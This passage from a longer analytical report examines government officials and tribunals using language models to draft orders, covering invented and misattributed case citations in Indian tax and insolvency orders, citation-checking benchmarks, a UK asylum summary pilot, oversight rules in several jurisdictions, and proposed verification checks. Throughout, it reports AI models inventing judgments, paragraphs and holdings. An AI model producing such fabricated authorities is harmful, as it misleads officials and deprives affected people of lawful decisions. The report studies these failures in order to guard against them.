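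*Commit or Abstain?* contains a newer test that is closer to what happens when an official wants a precedent that does not exist. Its author, Demir, took 5,314 passages from American judgments, each citing a case, and removed the description of that case's holding. Language models had to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages.

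Demir also tested four models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious chose a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it returned "none" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list. Accepting the best language model's answer only when one of these models agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations.

Demir tested mostly cheap language models and ran them at low reasoning settings, so stronger models would probably do better, but an officer can't assume that his department has bought the strongest.

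Software can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues collected 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were false, mostly because the researchers had altered them, and asked five models to find the false ones. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the false citations, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that roughly six in ten alarms were false, although a few of those may have been real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs.

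The model was much better at some checks than others. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports earlier results from the same project, in which the model caught every non-existent case. In the later results, it missed about a sixth of the citations that misstated what a real case had decided and nearly half of the wrong page references. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, far more than in a typical draft, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use. An officer who keeps checking good citations because of false alarms may soon start ignoring the alarms. Newer models probably do better, but some of the failures occurred because the model could not get the judgments it needed.

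Liu and colleagues also noticed that newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations into each document than older ones did, and cited less famous cases. Even if the error rate stayed the same, a reviewer would have more citations to check and would recognise fewer of the cases.

### Asylum summaries in the United Kingdom

The British government has published figures from a tool that officials now use. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two pilots run between May and December 2024. One tool summarised the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searched the department's information on conditions in other countries.

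Officials who had the summaries spent 23 fewer minutes per case reviewing transcripts, a reduction of 32%. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Reviewers who examined a sample of decisions found about the same quality with and without each tool.

But specialists had read every summary before the officials saw it, and had removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore can't show whether an asylum official would notice a bad summary, and one would expect quality to stay the same after that screening. Even so, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. To keep the pilot simple, the designers also left out references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for it.

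Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces an answer that the minister Alex Norris gave in April 2026, when the summary tool had just become operational. He stated that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. It is unclear how an official who reads both the summary and the full transcript saves 23 minutes. Officials may previously have reread the transcript before writing the decision and now use the summary to refresh their memory, as some users described. A less innocent explanation is that some officials read the summary and skimmed the rest.

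The Home Office did not report how much of the transcripts the officials read. It relied on the officials' own logs, a survey that 26 of 60 users answered, and eleven interviews in which nobody thought the summaries had influenced a decision. Such answers are weak evidence, since the Colorado adjudicators also thought well of their tool, although it did not improve their work.

The MP had asked Norris how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris cited quality checks on interviews and decisions, and a feedback system that the department was still setting up. He did not mention specialists reading each summary first. If the 9% rate persists without such specialists, about one claimant in eleven will have a faulty summary on file, and the main protection will be an official who reads the transcript. If the official doesn't read it, and the summary omits a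 fact he had to consider, the decision will have the same defect as the Australian minister's in *Peko-Wallsend*.

The average may also hide a worse rate in difficult cases. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, in which language models could trace the themes of a family's case over time but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially as the cases became more complex. Summaries are most useful to officials when a file is long and complicated, but relying on them is probably also riskiest then.

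### Counting the known cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court matters in which AI invented material, usually citations. It listed 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 10 October the total had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor's site. *Commit or Abstain?* gives a total of 2,203 from the same month and reports that 1,264 of those cases date from 2026. In 933 cases, somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, as the official in *Marhabba* did.

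Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, except for some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His total is therefore a minimum, and it can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text that somebody did check. The rapid growth probably reflects more use of AI, more careless use, and opponents learning to look up citations.

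Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, published an analysis of 114 cases involving lawyers, nearly all from one-person or small firms. Large firms may check more, or may have better tools and staff for checking. An assessing officer with a long list of cases and nobody to research the law is arguably in a similar position to a lawyer working alone.

Officials' orders are less likely to reach such a list than lawyers' filings. A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent who is paid to find fault with it and a judge who may look up its citations, while an official's order goes to the person who lost, who may have no lawyer and may pay without appealing. Even an appeal may not expose the error. In India, false authorities survived a first appeal.

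## What counts as adequate verification, 2023 to 2026

An official who signs a model's draft can't count on a reviewer or an appeal to find its mistakes, so his own checks before signing matter a great deal. Gujarat's tax department now tells its officers which sources to open and what to copy from them. Rules in Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly cover the tool and whether the person supervising it knows enough and has the power to disagree. An officer could comply with most of these foreign rules and still sign an order that cites an invented judgment.

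### Rules about the source

Five days after the Gujarat High Court raised the false citations in Faiz Enterprise's case, a senior official of the state tax department sent instructions on AI to the joint commissioners of its twelve divisions. According to Bar and Bench, the instructions let officers use AI only for assistance. An officer who finds a judgment, statutory provision, rule, circular or notification through AI must verify it in a primary official source before putting it in an order. If the tool has paraphrased the ratio of a judgment, the officer must find and reproduce the original paragraph. The officer must also confirm that the judgment is still good law, and give reasons for deciding that a judgment the taxpayer cited does not apply.

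The duty to reproduce the paragraph is probably the most useful part. An officer who follows it has to open the judgment, and the taxpayer can compare the paragraph with the published text.

The instructions rightly cover legislation too. In a footnote to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the judges describe an English case in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons accepted an AI-invented quotation from a statute and the supervising partners did not notice. When the High Court in London asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation that, according to the judges, AI had also produced.

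The Gujarat High Court wrote the instructions into its order and warned that any violation would be contempt. Indian legislation defines civil contempt as wilful disobedience, so an officer who opens a judgment but misunderstands it is probably not in contempt. An officer who knows the rule and never opens the judgment is at risk. The instructions bind only the state's own tax officers, so they don't cover the customs officer who penalised Gadiya or the official who cited irrelevant cases against Marhabba Overseas, who both worked in Gujarat for the central government.

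India's draft regulations for the courts, which accompany the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), are looser. Under the draft, AI output is only advisory, and "reasonable care shall be taken" to verify its accuracy before anyone uses it. But the responsible officer may dispense with verification altogether if he records his reasons in writing.

It is hard to think of a good reason not to look up a judgment. The general exception makes more sense for trivial tasks, such as sorting filings by date, but a separate clause already exempts administrative tools that the court's AI office has certified as reliable. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes deleting the general exception and requiring any order that relies on AI analysis to show independent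 application of mind to the law and the facts.

The court's AI committee published the draft on 3 June, a month before the *Pooja Ramesh Singh* ruling. That ruling leaves the exception with little practical value. If an officer waives the check and his order cites an invented judgment, a court must cancel the order anyway, and his written reasons for the waiver prove that nobody checked the citation. The draft also prevents him from blaming a hallucination to avoid accountability for a palpably wrong decision. At most, the waiver would protect him from a complaint that he had broken the regulations.

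The regulations are not yet in force. The comment period ended on 15 July 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026), the Chief Justice of India was still calling them a draft on 1 October. A Hindi article by Jagran (2026), online in late November, also calls them a draft. Even after the Court adopts them, the chief justice of each High Court will choose when they start in that court and the tribunals under it. The Jodhpur university proposes a limit of 24 months.

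They will not reach government departments either. The draft defines "Court" to include tribunals and statutory commissions that perform adjudicatory functions. It would therefore cover the insolvency tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* and the trial judge in Vijayawada, but not the assessing officer in the KMG Wires case or the customs officer who penalised Gadiya. The draft uses "quasi-adjudicatory" only for functions of a court as it defines the term. Departmental officers depend on whatever instructions their departments issue.

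### Rules about the tool and its supervisor

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies inside government departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point. That includes a tool that summarises an applicant's information for an officer, or a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision. However, the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute, so the directive would not cover the nearest Canadian equivalent of the officer who assessed KMG Wires.

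The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a version that predates the June 2025 amendments, requires departments to assess an automated decision system's likely impact on a four-level scale before using it. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision and the process must include specific points at which a person can intervene. Departments must also test the system for bias and, above the lowest level, have outside experts review it. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions a January 2025 guide to these reviews.

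These are checks on the system before it goes into use. They could show that a model invents too many judgments to be safe, but they give an officer no guidance on handling a particular judgment. The closest Canadian rule is in the Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work* (2024), an advice sheet for public servants. It warns them not to assume that output is correct, and not to use AI to generate material they "don't have the expertise to verify". The probationer in *Faiz Enterprise* would have failed that test, although an expert who doesn't check the output is not much safer.

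Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that these people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as welfare benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

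The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research the law. But the Act's preamble excludes tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law-enforcement category, and no other category clearly covers them. In both India and the EU, a judge's research tool is subject to stricter rules than a tax officer's.

European data protection regulators have gone further in describing what people overseeing AI need. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a report against simply adding a human to the process (EDPS, 2025). Its May 2026 checklist recommends that organisations define and document their oversight and match it to the risk (EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, analysis of failures, and whether operators may override or disregard the output.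 The Dutch regulator's guidance, summarised by Digital Policy Alert (2025), adds manageable workloads and enough time. Meeting these conditions does not itself verify an output, but officers can't check it properly without time and authority.

The UK's rules on automated decisions apply only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and Parliament has relaxed some of them. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, a guide for London's local authorities, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will allow fully automated decisions in more cases. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example of meaningful involvement from recruitment. An AI tool ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then makes the decision.

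The recruiter passes because she reads the candidates' answers as well as the tool's assessment of them. An assessing officer would do the equivalent by reading the taxpayer's reply along with the model's summary. It is unclear from the example whether the recruiter would have to notice that the tool had misread an answer.

### Six checks on a legal source

The Gujarat instructions come closest to a usable procedure for verifying precedents. Together with the cases since 2024, they suggest six checks, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

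1. The source exists. The officer finds the judgment or provision in an official report or database, and leaves it out of the order if he can't. Databases have gaps, so a missing entry does not prove that a model invented the case, but the person affected can't answer a judgment that nobody can find.
2. The citation matches. The names, court, year and reference all lead to the same judgment.
3. The passage exists. The paragraph appears in the judgment, in the words the draft attributes to it.
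4. The passage supports the proposition. The officer reads enough of the judgment to know that the court decided the point, and was not merely recording a lawyer's argument or a dissenting judge's opinion.
5. It is still good law. No higher court has overruled the judgment, and the provision was in force in the year that the case concerns.
6. The order answers the party. The officer compares the order with the person's reply and deals with its main points, including any judgments the person cited.

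The six authorities the insolvency tribunal cited in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* show how much the third check matters. The Supreme Court of India looked up each one and recorded what was wrong.

| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found | First check it fails |
|---|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | No such citation | The source exists |
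| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | No such citation | The source exists |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | No such citation | The source exists |
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The reference belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, which does not contain the paragraph | The citation matches |
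| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist | The passage exists |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist | The passage exists |

Looking up the references exposes four of the six. A tribunal member who searched a database for *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* would have found a real Supreme Court judgment at the reference the draft gave, and might well have stopped there. If he had deleted the other four and signed, the order would still have contained two invented paragraphs, and the July ruling would still have cancelled it. Supreme Court Observer notes that such errors are harder to detect than a wholly invented case because readers trust the familiar name.

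Kanoi (2026), in *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*, adds that the two real cases in *Faiz Enterprise* were cited under the wrong references, so a lookup would have shown a problem with all three of the officer's authorities. The citation of *Flock India* in the Marhabba order, which TaxGuru describes, would pass a lookup but fail the fourth check. The 2024 Tata Motors order fails the sixth check. None of these Indian orders visibly failed because a judgment was out of date, but the Thai study found that half of court decisions cited law that has since changed, which suggests that it will happen.

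Staff or ordinary software can do the first three checks. A text search shows whether the official judgment contains the exact sentence in the draft, and would have exposed all six of the tribunal's authorities. The draft court regulations also list "citation verification" among the permitted uses of AI, but a plain search is better where it is enough, since a language model may confirm a citation that isn't there. The fourth and sixth checks require the officer's own judgment, as does the fifth, at least when the law has changed in part.

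Verification takes time, but the work is manageable. Finding a judgment and its paragraph may take a few minutes, while understanding a long judgment can take an hour or more. An officer can reduce the work by citing less, since he does not have to verify a judgment he has deleted. Many tax orders need only the statute and one or two leading cases. The insolvency tribunal's second order in the Essel case relied only on the Contract Act and a clause of the guarantee.

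### Why a sample falls short

An officer short of time may check a few citations and, if they are genuine, trust the others. If one of a draft's ten citations is false, a random check of three has a 70% chance of missing it.

$$\frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{84}{120} = 0.7$$

If one of ten items is false and an official checks three at random, he will miss the false one 70% of the time. If he checks nine, he will still miss it 10% of the time.

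He doesn't know beforehand whether there is anything to find. If each citation has a 5% chance of being false, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that an order with six citations contains at least one false citation is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

So about one such order in four would be liable to cancellation in India, or one in three at the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. An officer using a better model, or one with a legal database, should do better, but he will seldom know the model's error rate on his kind of case.

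Citation errors are not really independent. If they were, a 5% error rate would make all six of a tribunal's authorities false in about one in 64 million orders. But a model presumably invents more when it is asked for support that doesn't exist, and then several citations in the same draft are false. At the same average error rate, fewer orders therefore contain a false citation than the roughly one in four expected with independent errors, but the affected orders contain more of them.

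Sampling works quite well on orders like that. Only two of the tribunal's six references survive a lookup, so someone who checked two at random would have had a one in fifteen chance of finding no false ones. Finding one would have given them every reason to check the rest. Sampling therefore tends to catch the worst drafts but miss those with a single false citation, which is equally fatal under the July ruling.

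A department can still use samples to estimate what share of its officers' citations are false. If an auditor checks 300 citations picked at random from a year's orders and finds none false, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if each order had ten citations, a 1% rate would still put a false citation in nearly one order in ten, so the audit does not show that any particular order is free of them.

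"Reasonable care" in the draft court regulations is flexible enough for an officer to argue that checking three citations out of ten meets it. The EDPS also accepts lighter oversight where the risk is low. The argument is weak for precedents, because checking the other seven takes little time and a single error cancels the order. It is stronger for a tool that transcribes or sorts thousands of routine documents, where occasional mistakes do too little harm to justify checking everything.

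### Summaries

An officer can catch a false citation by looking it up. But if a model leaves the taxpayer's main point out of a summary, he can check every sentence against the record, find each one accurate, and still miss that point.

To find an omission in the summary, the officer has to start with the reply, list its points and attached documents, and look for each of them in the summary. In the KMG Wires case, the list would have begun with the supplier's invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. But an officer who has made such a list has already read the reply, so the summary saves him very little work.

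The rules do not deal clearly with omissions. The draft court regulations require care to verify the "accuracy" of AI output, and an incomplete summary might meet that standard. Their definition of hallucination covers fabricated, misleading or unsupported material, so an omission fits it only if it makes the rest misleading. In the published accounts of the Gujarat instructions, the detailed duties concern legal sources, and only the general requirement of independent application of mind extends to the facts. *Peko-Wallsend* still provides the clearest rule on omissions.

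An officer with a very large file can't read everything, and the older cases never required it. The officer can sensibly read the person's own submissions in full, open the documents they rely on, and use the model's summary for the rest. The parties have a strong incentive to point out what matters, so their submissions are a reasonable guide to the file. This works less well for people without a lawyer, who may attach a decisive document without mentioning it. In their cases, the officer should at least look through the list of attachments personally.

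The officer could also send the summary to the person concerned, who is best placed to notice that their own argument is missing, and allow a week for corrections. The reasoning behind the disclosure rule in the 1938 stockyards case also applies to a summary by a tool that nobody can question. The draft court regulations would partly achieve this by having courts tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with document analysis in a way that may affect the proceedings. But a party who learns only that the court used a tool still doesn't know what the decision-maker saw, and neither did the Canadian applicant whose refusal letter carried a disclaimer.

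Disclosure would cause some delay, and parties would argue about wording. A department could limit disclosure to cases where the officer relied on the summary instead of the documents.

### Recommended outcomes

If a model recommends adding a loan to a company's income, the officer cannot check the recommendation in an official database. He has to decide the question himself and then compare his answer with the model's.

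An officer could write a short provisional view based on the file before he opens the recommendation, as in the experiment that made people answer first. If the two differ, he records which he prefers and why. If they agree, he should still be able to say what would have made him reject the recommendation. If he cannot, he was probably not free to refuse it in the sense that *Gordhandas Bhanji* requires.

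The officer also has to check the question put to the model. In the humanities grants case and in Robodebt, the question was wrong, so checking the answers would not have fixed the error. The officer therefore needs to see the model's instructions and source material and compare both with the test in the statute.

The Dutch guidance requires assessors to consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, and to have real authority to override it. Whether they can do this depends on their workload. An officer who must clear forty files in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each, which is not enough to read a 100-page reply, let alone form an independent view of it. A court or an auditor could do this calculation without asking the officer about his reasoning.

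A high acceptance rate alone cannot show whether officers are examining the files. Departments could learn more by planting errors. A supervisor would insert a few recommendations that she knows to be wrong and see who accepts them, since an officer who does isn't examining the files. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto the scanner screen. The supervisor would have to withdraw every planted recommendation before any order went out, and officers might reasonably resent the exercise.

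### Output that nobody read

Suppose an officer asks a model to decide a tax case and write the order. The order is correct, cites genuine judgments, gives sound reasons, and deals with each of the taxpayer's arguments. The officer signs it without reading it.

Under Indian law this order is defective, because the officer did not consider the case. But the taxpayer can hardly prove this from the order, which looks better than most orders officers write themselves. The Punjab and Haryana High Court had evidence in the SRO India case only because the officer forgot to delete the tool's suggestions.

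Failing to read an order is a problem even when the taxpayer gets a correct and well-reasoned decision. Justice Brown took more or less the opposite view of the visa tool in *Haghshenas*, and a duty that nobody can enforce may seem hardly worth having. But the order in this example is known to be correct only because the example stipulates it. In practice, nobody knows whether an unread order is right until somebody reads it, and the same habit produces unread orders that are wrong.

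Logs would help in some cases. DLA Piper lists them among the matters in the EDPS checklist, and many tools could keep them automatically. A log of the officer's requests, the model's output and the time he signed would show whether he changed anything. If the model finished a twelve-page order at 11.02 and he signed it at 11.04, he did not read it properly, but a gap of forty minutes would not prove that he did. The judge in the humanities grants case had a record of this kind, though she also had sworn testimony.

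Under the draft court regulations, each court would keep a register of the AI systems it has approved, with their audits and incidents, and a database of incidents. Neither would show whether a particular judge had read a particular draft. Courts would also have to declare their own use of AI on a prescribed form, which the published draft does not include. The Jodhpur university asks the committee to include the form in the final version.

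Supreme Court Observer suggests another possibility, which is for officers to record their material use of AI and the checks they carried out. For each judgment, an officer could note where he found it, the paragraph he relied on, and the date. A bare statement that he had verified everything would prove no more than the Secretary's did in the *Morgan* case of 1936. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* (2026) reports that the Kerala High Court requires a countersignature on all AI output, which has the same weakness but at least identifies who is responsible.

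A detailed record is better because other people can test it. If an officer writes that he read paragraph 23 of a judgment with only 19 paragraphs, the taxpayer can show that he did not. But a model could also fill in the record, and would usually do so plausibly. The access log of an official legal database is harder to fake, and it shows whether anyone in the office opened the judgment, though not whether they read it.

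Logs of requests to a model can reveal an official's doubts and half-formed opinions, which the 1941 *Morgan* ruling protects from questioning. The draft court regulations forbid any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations. If every losing party could read the logs, officers would ask their questions on private phones, where there is no log. It seems better for the department to keep the logs and for a court to examine them only if the challenger can point to something specific, such as a false citation, leftover text from the tool, or an order signed minutes after the reply arrived.

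Courts could encourage departments to keep such records by counting their absence against the department. Indian courts may already presume that evidence a party withholds would have gone against it, and South African law has a similar presumption about missing reasons. A department that used a model for an order and deleted the record would then have to show in some other way that its officer had considered the case. Such a rule would have helped the Canadian visa applicants who complained that the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets.

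A record of a hearing is probably better evidence than any log. An officer who asks the taxpayer about a particular invoice and follows up on the answer shows that he knows the file and is thinking about it. A model might suggest the first question, but an officer who has not read the file will have trouble following up on the answer. India's tax department could record the video hearings in its faceless scheme.
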